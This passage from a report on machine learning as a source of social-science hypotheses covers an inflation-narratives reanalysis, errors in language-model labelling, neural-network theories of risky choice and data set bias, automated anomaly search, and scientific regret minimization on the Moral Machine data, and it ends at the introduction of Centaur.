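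Such a trial would be large but feasible. If 15% of families in the control group were reported again and the search reduced this to 12%, each group would need about 2,000 families, and more in practice because each investigator handles many families. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran a randomised evaluation with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Supervisors who saw an algorithm's risk score made decisions that led to fewer later maltreatment referrals. In the *Better Together* (2025) trial, hundreds of social workers used an algorithm in real time, and the researchers measured injuries to children.

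### How households explain inflation

The Michigan study benchmarked the five themes against another model, but a survey on inflation allows a comparison with human readers. In *Narratives about the Macroeconomy* (2026), Andre, Haaland and colleagues collected households' explanations of inflation during the surge of 2021–22. One respondent blamed the Federal Reserve for printing money and called the dollar "weak trash". Human coders read every answer and turned it into a diagram of causes.

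Dell and Rambachan reanalysed 2,951 of these answers with HypotheSAEs and held out 589 of them for testing. The outcome was the inflation each respondent expected. As with the headlines, the method selected 20 features and named them. The table shows how much of the variation in expected inflation each set of features explained in the held-out answers.

| Features | Number | Test R² |
|---|---|---|
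| Structured covariates | 10 | 0.108 |
| Covariates + autoencoder features | 30 | 0.167 |
| Covariates + named concepts | 30 | 0.147 |
| Covariates + original hand-coding | 489 | 0.184 |

The hand-coding adds 0.076 to what the structured covariates explain, and the named concepts add 0.039, or 51% as much. Dell and Rambachan put the share for the unnamed autoencoder features at 77%, which is a gain of 0.059. Naming the features therefore loses 0.020 of that gain, about a third.

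Some of this loss probably comes from replacing graded scores with present-or-absent labels. An autoencoder feature can score high for an answer entirely about money printing and low for one that mentions it in passing, but marking the concept as present or absent treats the two answers alike. The rest of the loss comes from names that are slightly too broad or too narrow, and from mistakes in applying them. To measure how much the grading matters, researchers could replace each feature's score with 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not, then fit the model again. If R² fell from 0.167 to about 0.147, the names themselves would account for almost none of the loss.

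These percentages are less exact than they look. With 589 answers, an R² of this size has a standard error of nearly 0.03. Comparisons on the same answers are more precise, but a gap of 0.020 could still be largely due to chance. The hand-coding is also at a disadvantage, because a model has to learn how to use 479 coded features from only 2,362 training answers. With a larger survey, the hand-coding would probably gain more than the 20 concepts would, and the 51% would fall.

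Many of the 20 concepts match categories that the human coders used, such as monetary policy, the energy crisis, government spending and supply chains. Others predict expectations but have no close match in the hand-coding. They include blaming President Biden, particularly by a nickname, and mentioning pipeline shutdowns or government "giveaways".

A nickname for the president is more likely to reveal which party a person supports than what they think causes inflation. The coders were recording causes, so they had little reason to note it. If supporters of the opposition expect higher inflation whichever party holds the presidency, the nickname has the same weakness as the requests for unanimous consent in Congress, and its association with expected inflation could reverse in a survey taken under a Republican president. The pipeline story is a better candidate for an experiment, because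 researchers can give it to only some respondents and then ask all of them what inflation they expect.

### What the interpreter already knows

A language model asked to describe a difference may give an answer it could have given without seeing the documents. The Michigan notes are presumably confidential, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data, but writing about confirmation bias and good social work certainly is. This concern is greater for the survey answers about inflation, because newspapers in 2022 often discussed supply chains and energy prices, and the training data may also include the survey's published results.

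Researchers can measure this by asking the same model for its 20 best guesses before it sees any answers, then testing those guesses on the same held-out data. Only the improvement over those guesses comes from the data. Researchers can also check whether the model is just telling familiar stories by giving it piles of answers sorted at random, a control like the randomly morphed faces suggested for the mug shots.

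Neither problem makes a hypothesis false, since a familiar idea can still predict well in new data. Exposure does more harm when the model also marks the held-out texts and either those texts or its training data reveal the outcomes. If a case note ends with the decision to open a case, the model may be more likely to mark it as containing "corroborated harm". Researchers can prevent this by removing such sentences before the model marks the notes. If the model may have memorised the texts, researchers need texts written after its training ended, or a model whose training data they can inspect.

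Human interpreters would also favour their own explanations, so using them would not remove the difficulty. A proper comparison would give the same piles to people and to several language models, then test all the resulting names on the same held-out texts. The inflation reanalysis comes close, but the comparison was uneven. The coders read every answer and were not trying to predict expectations, whereas HypotheSAEs chose its 20 concepts because they predicted expectations.

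Using several language models is also a weaker safeguard than using several people. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains that leading models have similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training from human feedback, which push them towards the same answers. Five models that propose the same theme may therefore provide little more evidence for it than one model would.

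### Errors in counting a concept

Once a theme has a name, researchers increasingly use a language model to count how often it occurs, too. The count can depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. Dell and Rambachan cite Baumann and colleagues, who repeated the labelling tasks of 21 published studies and could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant with a few paraphrases of the prompt. Agreement between models doesn't rule out errors either, because models tend to make mistakes on the same items.

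Errors are most harmful when they differ between the groups being compared. Suppose that the better investigators and the others both mention adequate care in 40% of their notes. The language model finds 90% of the better investigators' mentions, because they state it plainly, but only 65% of the others', because they put it among other details. If the model never marks the theme in a note that lacks it, it will report the theme in 36% of the better investigators' notes and 26% of the others'. The difference of 10 points, about the size of the one in Michigan, would come entirely from the mentions the model missed.

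The remedy is to have trained people label a random sample of the notes by a written rule, and to use their labels to correct the model's count:

corrected share = model's share in all notes + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

For the better investigators, people find that the model missed the theme in 4% of the sampled notes, so the corrected share is 36 + 4 = 40%. For the others, the model missed it in 14%, so the corrected share is 26 + 14 = 40%, and the difference disappears. The correction works no matter how biased the model is, because it measures the errors directly and needs no assumption about their cause. A more accurate model only makes the result more precise.

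Dell and Rambachan think a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no concept if the model is reasonably accurate. In the example, with 200 labelled notes from each group, the corrected difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, compared with about 5 points if the researchers used only the human labels.

Researchers have to draw the sample at random, or at least with a known probability above zero for every note. Labelling only notes that contain the word "safe" is not enough, because the model may make different mistakes in the rest. For a rare theme, such as dangerous conduct, researchers can sample more heavily from notes likely to contain it and give those notes less weight in the calculation.

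In *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a language model marked whether child welfare case notes indicated progress towards a family's goals, a task that Moon and colleagues had validated on 6,031 hand-labelled notes about 100 families. The researchers then used the labels to compare families under teams in inner Toronto with those under teams in outer Toronto. For this comparison, they need to know the error rate in each area, not just the average accuracy. Notes about the same family tend to resemble one another, so 6,031 notes about only 100 families provide less information about these error rates than the number of notes suggests.

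## Gambles: theories of risky choice learned from large experiments

Gambles are simpler than case notes, which need an interpreter because researchers don't know in advance which properties matter. A list of prizes and probabilities describes a gamble completely. Economists and psychologists already have theories of how people choose between gambles, and a predictive model can show where those theories fail.

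In the largest experiment of this kind, neural networks predicted choices better than any existing theory. The results suggested that people value a prize differently depending on the other option. A later comparison with laboratory data showed that the networks had also learned how noisily the online participants chose.

### One gamble, two theories

Suppose someone can choose between $6 for certain and a ticket with a 5% chance of winning $100. The ticket's expected value is 0.05 × 100 = $5. Expected utility theory replaces each prize with its utility, which is how much the money is worth to that person, and usually assumes that each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. If the utility of *x* dollars is *x*^0.88, the $6 has a utility of 4.8 and the ticket has an expected utility of 0.05 × 57.5 = 2.9, so the theory predicts that the person will take the $6.

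People who like lottery tickets do the opposite. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, which explains this by also replacing each probability with a decision weight. If a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, the ticket is worth 0.13 × 57.5 = 7.5, and the person takes it. The theory also treats outcomes as gains or losses and gives losses more weight. If losses count double and we ignore the curve in utility, a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $60 is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 2 × 60 = −10, so people refuse it even though it pays $20 on average.

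In both theories, each gamble has a value of its own, which does not depend on what else is on offer.

### Theories as limits on a neural network

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with people's choices from 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many pairs as in the largest previous data set. The pairs belong to a larger collection called choices13k, in which 14,711 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each faced 20 pairs. About 23 people saw each pair. The networks predicted the share of choices that went to each gamble.

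Peterson and colleagues did not train one flexible network and then try to explain it. They trained a series of networks, each of which could represent only one class of theory. The expected utility network could learn any utility curve *u*, but it had to combine utilities and probabilities as the theory requires:

*V*(A) = Σ *u*(*xᵢ*) *pᵢ*

P(A) = *e*^(η*V*(A)) ÷ [*e*^(η*V*(A)) + *e*^(η*V*(B))]

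Here *xᵢ* is a prize, *pᵢ* is its probability, and η measures how consistently people choose the gamble with the higher value. Because the network searches for the best possible curve, if it predicts worse than a less restricted network, the restriction is probably the reason rather than a poor choice of curve. Each restriction is therefore a hypothesis about people, which researchers can test by measuring the network's errors on unseen pairs. They state the hypothesis before training, so they don't have to name a pattern afterwards and risk reading their own ideas into it.

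| Network | What it can learn | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | a utility for each prize | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | also a weight for each probability | 82.33% |
| Context-dependent | any function of both gambles | 84.81% |

The last column is the share of unseen pairs in which the network and most participants favoured the same gamble. This share doesn't distinguish a narrow majority from an overwhelming one, so Peterson and colleagues relied mainly on the mean squared error. By that measure, a network that could assign any value to each gamble, but only independently of the other gamble, improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. Letting the network use information about both gambles together brought the largest improvement.

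These differences appear only with a lot of data. The learned utility curve needed about a quarter of the pairs to beat every formula researchers had proposed. With as few pairs as earlier experiments used, theories written by people tended to predict better than the networks. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple.

### What the other gamble changes

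The context-dependent network shows that the alternative matters, but not how. Peterson and colleagues therefore trained a second series, in which the utilities and decision weights could depend on selected information *c*₁ and *c*₂:

*V*(A) = Σ *u*(*xᵢ*, *c*₁) π(*pᵢ*, *c*₂)

Predictions improved only slightly when a prize's utility could depend on the other prizes in the same gamble, but they improved a great deal when it could depend on the prizes in both gambles. For example, the value of a $20 prize might change when the alternative pays up to $100 instead of up to $10. Also letting the decision weights depend on the probabilities in both gambles added little further improvement.

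To find a simpler theory with this property, they looked for pairs of gambles where expected utility theory and the best network disagreed most. Scientific regret minimization, covered in the next section, uses a similar approach. In some of these pairs, one gamble was worse than the other in every outcome. Others involved a choice between a likely loss and high uncertainty.

The resulting mixture of theories has two utility curves and two weighting curves. One utility curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One weighting curve leaves probabilities as they are, and the other exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much each curve contributes. When one gamble is clearly worse, the model instead predicts a fixed share of choices for it. Its predictions matched the majority choice on 84.15% of unseen pairs, almost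 as often as the unrestricted network's, and it needed less data to do well.

The hypothesis is that people especially dislike losses, or exaggerate small chances, only in some choices. The size of the largest and smallest prizes, and how much the prizes vary, best predict which utility curve the model uses. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with 1,000 pairs of gambles and new participants.

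### Whether the improvement is too large

*Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) describes a "paradox of excess predictability". In the Zurich lottery data from the first section, prospect theory was 95% complete, so no model that used only the lotteries could reduce prospect theory's error by more than about 5%. But the best networks have reduced its error on choices by nearly 50%.

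Most of the paradox disappears once we compare the same kind of error. The Zurich figure concerns individual answers, which differ from person to person, while the networks predict the share of a group that chooses a gamble, which averages out those differences. Suppose prospect theory predicts shares with a mean squared error of 0.02 and a network halves that to 0.01. If 70% of people choose gamble A, predicting one person's choice adds an unavoidable error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total errors for individual choices are then 0.23 and 0.22, a reduction of only 4%. When Peterson and colleagues fitted models to individual participants, the mixture of theories had an error of 0.058 and prospect theory 0.063, a difference of 8%.

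How well simple theories predict also depends on the range of gambles. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) lists several kinds of problem where economic models predict almost as well as machine learning, including pricing lotteries with two or three outcomes. The pairs of gambles in choices13k vary much more, so simple theories have more opportunities to fail.

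### The same models on laboratory choices

A model that has learned how people choose should also predict choices in other experiments. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested this with two smaller data sets from prediction competitions in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. CPC15 contains the choices of 446 participants who faced 150 pairs of gambles in laboratories at two Israeli universities. CPC18 contains CPC15 plus more pairs from the same laboratories.

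A network trained on 150 pairs alone would memorise them, so Thomas and colleagues first trained theirs on artificial choices generated by a psychological theory, then on the real ones. The theory was BEAST, which combines each gamble's expected value with four kinds of mental simulation, such as imagining the worst outcome. This training technique came from *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019).

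The table shows mean squared errors on each test set, multiplied by 100.

| Model | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST alone | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then CPC15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| The same network with added noise | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| Network trained on choices13k | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |

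An error of 0.53 corresponds to a typical miss of about 7 percentage points, and 2.77 to about 17. The laboratory network's failure on choices13k is weak evidence by itself, because 150 pairs may be too few to learn from. The choices13k networks' failure on the laboratory data is stronger evidence, because networks trained on thousands of pairs should do well on a small set of similar ones. They did much worse on the laboratory data than on their own held-out test set. They had done well on that test set, so they had not simply memorised the training pairs. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the two groups of people had chosen differently, a problem known as data set bias.

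### Tracing the difference

The experiments share few pairs of gambles, so nobody could compare the two groups' choices directly. Thomas and colleagues used two networks, one trained on each data set, to predict choices for the same 14,568 problems, and studied where the predictions differed. In a linear regression, the numbers that define each gamble explained only 12% of the variation in the difference between the predictions. Adding simple calculated quantities, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychological research raised it to 58%.

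The most useful features all measured how much better one gamble was than the other. The clearest case is stochastic dominance, in which one gamble is at least as likely as the other to yield any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. In nearly all such problems, people in the laboratory chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time. In choices13k, the range was 62% to 97%.

Thomas and colleagues also tried SHAP, which was much less helpful. It assigned the most importance to the individual prizes and probabilities, which is accurate but not very informative. The difference in expected value combines all the prizes and probabilities and is not itself an input to the network, so SHAP divides its importance among them. The researchers found the pattern because earlier theorists had defined the right combinations.

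They then modelled the online choices as laboratory choices with added noise. Some participants guess, and the rest choose as people do in the laboratory but less consistently. If *p* is the laboratory network's prediction, the predicted online share is

*g* × 0.5 + (1 − *g*) × σ(*f* × ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)])

where σ again turns a number into a probability. The best fit had *g* = 0.276 and *f* = 0.624, so about 28% of participants guess. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people choose the better gamble, the second group's share falls to 86% and the total to

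0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × 0.86 = 76%

This change reduced the laboratory network's error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53, close to the 1.30 of a network trained on choices13k. The two parameters came from the choices13k training data, so the improved score does not reflect transfer alone. But two parameters are very few for 14,568 problems. The adjusted predictions also accounted for 77% of the variation in the online network's predictions, more than all the features in the regression did.

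The average shares would be the same whether 28% of people always guessed or everyone guessed 28% of the time, so the fit does not show who was guessing. Individual records could separate the two explanations, because a person who always guesses would choose the worse gamble about half the time in every problem with an obvious answer.

The experiments differed in other ways. Laboratory participants made 750 decisions each and earned about 45 shekels on average, while the online workers received $0.75 plus a bonus. The online results may be at least as good a guide to ordinary decisions as the laboratory results. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that laboratory participants often fail attention checks, and that Mechanical Turk workers did better on a similar check.

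### How guessing can look like context

Guessing could also account for part of the evidence that people value a gamble differently depending on the alternative. In every network that values gambles separately, the odds of choosing one gamble over another depend only on the difference between their values. Suppose 80% of people choose A over B, and 80% choose B over C. The odds are 4 to 1 each time, so the network has to predict odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, for A over C. But if 28% of participants guess, no gamble can be expected to get more than 86% of the choices, because half the guessers would pick the other one. Unlike a network that values gambles separately, a context-dependent network can learn this ceiling, so it could predict choices better even if everyone who pays attention values each gamble separately.

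To find out how much this matters, researchers could add a guessing rate to every network in the series and retrain them. If the context-dependent network kept most of its advantage, guessing would not explain it. BEAST gives some reason to expect this result, because it also uses information from both gambles together and did well in earlier competitions with laboratory data.

The replication with 1,000 pairs does not settle the question, because its participants also took part online, through Prolific, and may also have guessed. In 2024, three of the original researchers restated the finding that a version of prospect theory with context-dependent curves predicts as well as an unrestricted network. That is still a fair description of choices13k. For people in general, the context effect is a plausible hypothesis, but the size of the effect is unknown. The fixed share that the mixture of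 theories assigns to dominated gambles is probably too high for participants in a laboratory.

### Starting from a theory

In the table of errors, the network trained on BEAST and then on choices13k had lower error on all three test sets than the network trained on choices13k alone. BEAST had an advantage on the laboratory data because its designers had fitted it to CPC15, but that does not explain the lower error on choices13k, where BEAST alone did badly. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) similarly concludes that anchoring predictions on a behavioural theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts poorly.

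A theory may help because it rules out patterns that people are unlikely to follow, so the network needs fewer choices to learn the rest. For researchers seeking hypotheses, it also narrows the search to what the theory leaves unexplained. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, extended the work to two-player games, using more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games. Their network predicted choices better than the leading theories, and they then modified it into a model that people can interpret.

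Liang argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be more valuable than one that predicts very accurately in a single setting. Dell and Rambachan cite work from 2025 and 2026 to support the claim that economic theories transfer to new settings where black-box models may fail. By that standard, a network's accuracy within choices13k matters less than its accuracy on people and problems unlike those it was trained on. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether the more restricted networks in Peterson and colleagues' series would transfer better than the unrestricted one.

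### Searching a network for paradoxes

Economists have often improved a theory by inventing a few choices that it cannot explain. Maurice Allais produced the most famous example in 1953.

| | Lottery 0 | Lottery 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

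Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice means *u*(1) > 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.10 *u*(5), so 0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5). The second choice means 0.11 *u*(1) < 0.10 *u*(5), and no utility curve can satisfy both inequalities.

Allais found this example by intuition. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, find such examples by searching a trained network. They treat the search as a game between a falsifier and a theory. The falsifier proposes a few choices, together with the network's predictions for them. The theory responds with the utility curve that fits those predictions best. The falsifier then adjusts the prizes and probabilities to make even the best fit worse, and the two continue in turn. In symbols, the falsifier looks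 for

max over choices [ min over utility curves (average error of the theory) ]

The second method resembles the morphing of mug shots. It starts from one choice and changes the probabilities and prizes to shift the network's prediction as much as possible, but only in directions that leave expected utility theory's prediction the same for every utility curve. After either search, Mullainathan and Rambachan keep only the cases where no increasing utility curve could explain the predicted choices.

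They first tried the methods on a simulated person who follows a version of prospect theory. The searches found 309 anomalies. Some were of the same kind as the well-known common ratio effect, and others were of kinds they had not seen in the literature. One of the new anomalies was this pair of choices.

| | Lottery 0 | Lottery 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 22% chance of $6.71, 78% chance of $8.98 | $7.17 for certain |
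| Second choice | 49% chance of $6.71, 51% chance of $8.98 | 45% chance of $7.17, 55% chance of $8.04 |

Lottery 0 gets worse and lottery 1 gets better between the first choice and the second, so anyone who prefers lottery 1 at first should still prefer it. The simulated person switches to lottery 0 instead. This person's decision weights for uncertain prizes add up to less than 1, so lottery 1's value falls from 7.17 to about 6.41 when it stops being certain, even though it can never pay less than before. Lottery 0's value falls only from about 6.86 to 6.61.

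### What the search found in real choices

Mullainathan and Rambachan then trained a small network on 8,831 of the choices13k pairs and searched it for anomalies. They found 881 among lotteries with two prizes. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would choose a stochastically dominated lottery. The other 128 were reversals of the kinds found in the simulation, including 72 like the example above. Among lotteries with three prizes, 1,634 of the 1,982 anomalies involved dominance.

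They consider the large number of dominance violations unsurprising because violations occur in 14% of the pairs in choices13k. But that figure must include pairs where only a minority chose the dominated lottery. Thomas and colleagues found that the better lottery got at least 62% of the choices in nearly all problems where one lottery dominated the other. Guessing can move the worse lottery's share towards 50% but not above it, so it cannot explain why a majority would choose that lottery. Many of the 753 predictions may therefore be wrong.

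The search tends to turn up such errors because it selects gambles where the network's predictions differ most from the theory's. They may differ because the network has captured something about people or because its prediction is wrong. In one published anomaly, the network predicts that most people would take $4.63 for certain over a lottery with a 15% chance of $4.30, a 61% chance of $6.17 and a 24% chance of $8.51. They would be giving up an 85% chance of at least $1.54 more to avoid a 15% chance of getting 33 cents less. This prediction seems more likely to be an error than a discovery about caution.

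Only new choices can show which reversals are mistakes and which are discoveries, so Mullainathan and Rambachan tested 60 of them on just over 1,000 participants from Prolific, with real payments. The combination of choices that expected utility theory rules out occurred 11.4% of the time for the anomalies related to the common ratio effect, 8.5% for those like the example above, and 7.2% for lotteries with three prizes. They describe these rates as similar to those for established anomalies, and the 2025 revision of *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* keeps this comparison.

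Occasional mistakes could produce rates of this size. Suppose everyone prefers lottery 1 in both choices but picks the wrong lottery 10% of the time. The forbidden combination, lottery 1 and then lottery 0, would occur in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases. Researchers could measure the rate of mistakes by asking each participant the same questions twice. If people contradicted themselves much less often on identical questions than on the anomalies, mistakes alone would not explain the reversals.

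The rates also limit how strong the reversals can be. If 60% of people chose lottery 1 first and 60% chose lottery 0 second, at least 20% must have made both choices. With a violation rate of 8.5%, the two shares can average at most about 54%. This experiment therefore shows at most a small tendency to reverse, though the search may have found real weaknesses in expected utility theory.

### When a readable version is hard to find

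The mixture of theories is nearly as accurate as the unrestricted network and much easier to read. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) argue in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that researchers cannot always expect both. For some kinds of readable model, finding one that matches an accurate black box may take an impractical amount of computation, even if such a model exists.

Their main example is a rule for choosing an option by counting its attractive features. Each feature *zᵢ* is 1 if the option has it and 0 if not, and a person chooses the option if

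*a*₁*z*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂ + … + *a_d* *z_d* ≥ *b*

In the readable version, every weight *aᵢ* is either 0 or 1, so the weights mark which features matter. Someone might buy a car only if it is electric and cheap. The weights for "electric", "white" and "cheap" are then 1, 0 and 1, and the threshold *b* is 2.

If the weights can be any numbers, a computer can quickly find a set that fits the choices. It might return 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8 with a threshold of 1.3, which gives the same answers for every car. With three features, it is easy to see that colour makes no difference. With hundreds, many small weights may together determine some choices, and rounding them to 0 or 1 can change the answers.

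Finding weights of 0 and 1 that fit the data is NP-hard: no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. They call the search for a model of the required form proper learning, and the search for any accurate predictor improper learning. If the NP-hard problem has no fast solution, then there is no fast, general way to turn accurate predictors into readable rules, because a researcher could use it to solve that problem by quickly finding unrestricted weights and then converting them.

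Reichman and colleagues claim only that conversion is intractable in the worst case. This matters little when there are few features. A computer can try all of the roughly one million sets of weights for 20 features, but for 100 features there are more than 10³⁰ sets. Descriptions of gambles are short, so a more likely obstacle with gambles is that no simple rule predicts as well as the network. The computational barrier is a greater concern for texts and images, where a model may use thousands of features.

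## Moral dilemmas and Centaur: using a black box to correct a theory

Researchers can use an accurate network to correct a readable theory even when nobody can turn the network itself into a readable rule. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes a procedure for this. The researcher fits a theory and a black box to the same large data set, finds the cases where their predictions differ most, and works out what those cases have in common. The researcher then adds a term for that shared feature to the theory, refits it, and repeats the search until the two models predict about equally well. "Regret" is a term from machine learning, and here it means that a theory counts as wrong only where a better prediction was possible.

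### Why the comparison is with the black box

A simpler approach would be to look for the cases where the theory's predictions differ most from people's choices, but many of those differences are due to chance.

Suppose a canteen offers 1,000 pairs of lunches, and 20 people choose from each pair. A theory predicts that, for every pair, half of them will choose the first lunch. This is right for 950 pairs. In the other 50, the first lunch comes with a free dessert, and 70% of people would choose that lunch.

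With only 20 answers per pair, chance moves the observed share by 20 points or more in about 110 of the 950 ordinary pairs. About 30 of the dessert pairs also differ from the theory by that much. Nearly four in five of these 140 pairs therefore differ only by chance, and a researcher who reads through them may well invent a reason for these chance differences.

A well-trained black box that is given the contents of each lunch can learn from all the dessert pairs together. Their 1,000 answers are enough to estimate the 70% rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The model's predictions for the ordinary pairs stay close to 50%, because nothing about those lunches predicts the chance differences. The 50 pairs where its predictions differ most from the theory's will therefore be almost entirely dessert pairs.

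In symbols, let *f* be the true share, *g* the theory's prediction and *y* the observed share, which includes noise with variance σ². Then

average of (*y* − *g*)² = average of (*f* − *g*)² + σ²

In the canteen, the theory's real error contributes 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002, and the noise contributes about 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.0125, six times as much. If the researcher replaces the observed share with the black box's prediction *f̂*, the noise disappears and the black box's own errors take its place:

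average of (*f̂* − *g*)² = average of (*f* − *g*)² + average of 2(*f* − *g*)(*f̂* − *f*) + average of (*f̂* − *f*)²

Agrawal and colleagues recommend using the black box once the last two terms add up to less than σ². This should happen eventually, because the black box's errors shrink as the dataset grows. In a simulation where the true curve was known, once the network's error fell below the noise, its differences from a simple theory matched the theory's true errors better than the raw data's differences from the theory did.

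That condition is not quite sufficient. A black box that copied the theory would meet it, because the middle term would be negative, but its predictions would never differ from the theory's, so comparing them would reveal nothing. In practice, Agrawal and colleagues waited until the network predicted held-out choices better than the theory, which a copy could not do. The method also misses real effects that are too rare for the black box to learn.

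### Fifteen million choices about a driverless car

Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions from people in over 200 countries about whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot spare everyone. They used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups were drawn from 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog.

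Their starting theory gives each side a value:

*v* = Σ *uᵢlᵢ* + Σ *λₘfₘ*

The first sum adds up the worth *uᵢ* of each type of character, multiplied by the number *lᵢ* of them on that side. The second sum covers moral rules that apply however many characters are on each side. At first there were two rules. One penalised a side if saving it required the car to swerve, and the other if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. The higher a side's value, the more likely people are to save it. The network used the same facts about each dilemma but had over 3,000 parameters, compared with the theory's 22. The theory predicted better with little data, but the network overtook it with more, as happened with gambles.

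The largest difference between the theory and the raw choices came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 participants, 99.4% chose to kill the people. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people, so Agrawal and colleagues treat the 99.4% as noise.

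Ordinary chance cannot be the reason, because the standard error for 649 independent answers is under 2 percentage points. A fault in the data is more likely. For instance, one person or program may have submitted the same answer hundreds of times. The network's prediction was unaffected because similar dilemmas did not show the same anomaly. So the method can also protect against an isolated artefact, though a fault that affected all similar dilemmas would distort the network's predictions too.

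The theory and the network differed most on dilemmas in which the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In the theory, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in worth between the person and the animal. In the dilemma where their predictions differed most, the theory predicted that 69.9% of people would choose to kill the person, and the network predicted 27.2%. Of the 2,541 people who faced it, 30.1% did.

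Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that people save humans over animals regardless of who is breaking the law. The next group of errors led them to add a rule that people favour the young over the old. Both contrasts were among six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, so Agrawal and colleagues added the other four: fat or fit, male or female, high or low status, and more or fewer lives. In later rounds they added contrasts such as pregnant women against other people, and then combinations of contrasts, crossing signals and swerving.

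The table shows each version's accuracy on held-out dilemmas and the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen decision to save one side above a randomly chosen decision to save the other.

| Model | Accuracy | Chance of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting theory | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| + six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| + further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| + combinations of two | 76.4% | 0.829 |
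| + combinations of three | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

Taking 0.5 as the score for guessing, the starting theory was 94% complete and the final one is 99% complete. The new terms matter a lot in particular dilemmas but little on average. Recovering contrasts that the designers had built in is also more a test of the method than a discovery. The test is still demanding, because a rule such as "all humans on one side, all animals on the other" depends on at least 20 inputs at once, and a standard search through pairs and triples of inputs would not have found it.

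### Three new claims and their tests

The later rounds produced claims that the designers had not built in. Agrawal and colleagues tested three of these claims in preregistered experiments with 2,086 people recruited on Mechanical Turk.

After Agrawal and colleagues added the rule that favours humans over animals, the theory began to fail when the human was a criminal, so they had to exclude criminals from the rule. In the experiment, participants chose between a dog and either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another man. They saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than the others, and all 18 comparisons were significant. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanization, but a theory that simply gives criminals a low worth would predict the same result. The evidence that people also deny criminals a protection they give other humans comes from the fitted model, which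 already included that low worth.

The second claim concerns children who break the law. In the starting theory, adding an adult to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman should change nothing, because the adult's worth cancels out:

(girl + adult) − (old woman + adult) = girl − old woman

The network's predictions differed from this only when the girl's side was crossing illegally. Adding the adult then made people less willing to save that side, perhaps because they excuse a child who crosses alone but blame an adult who should know better. In the experiment, Agrawal and colleagues found three of the four significant differences they had predicted. They had also predicted no difference in eight other comparisons, and found none in seven of them.

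The third claim concerns pedestrians at a crossing with no signal. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people's willingness to save that person was about halfway between the figures for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for a man or a large person, their willingness was close to the figure for illegal crossing. Four of the eight predictions were that there would be a difference and four that there would be none, and all eight were correct.

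This is stronger evidence than most cases in this report provide, because the predictions were specific and the participants were new. The evidence is weakest for the predictions of no difference, since with 489 answers to each dilemma, the second experiment could have missed a gap of up to about 6 points. The experiments also used the Moral Machine's own pictures, so they confirm how people answer this kind of question but don't show whether people excuse children or dehumanize criminals elsewhere.

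### Centaur and Psych-101

Few topics in psychology have millions of recorded choices, which limits how often researchers can train their own black box. Binz, Akata and colleagues provide a trained one in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains a text version of every session from 160 experiments on topics such as memory, gambling and learning, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. A typical entry explains the rules for two slot machines, then lists each machine the participant chose and the points it gave.

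They then created Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, to predict the participants' choices in these texts. They kept the original model fixed and trained only small additions, equal to 0.15% of its parameters.

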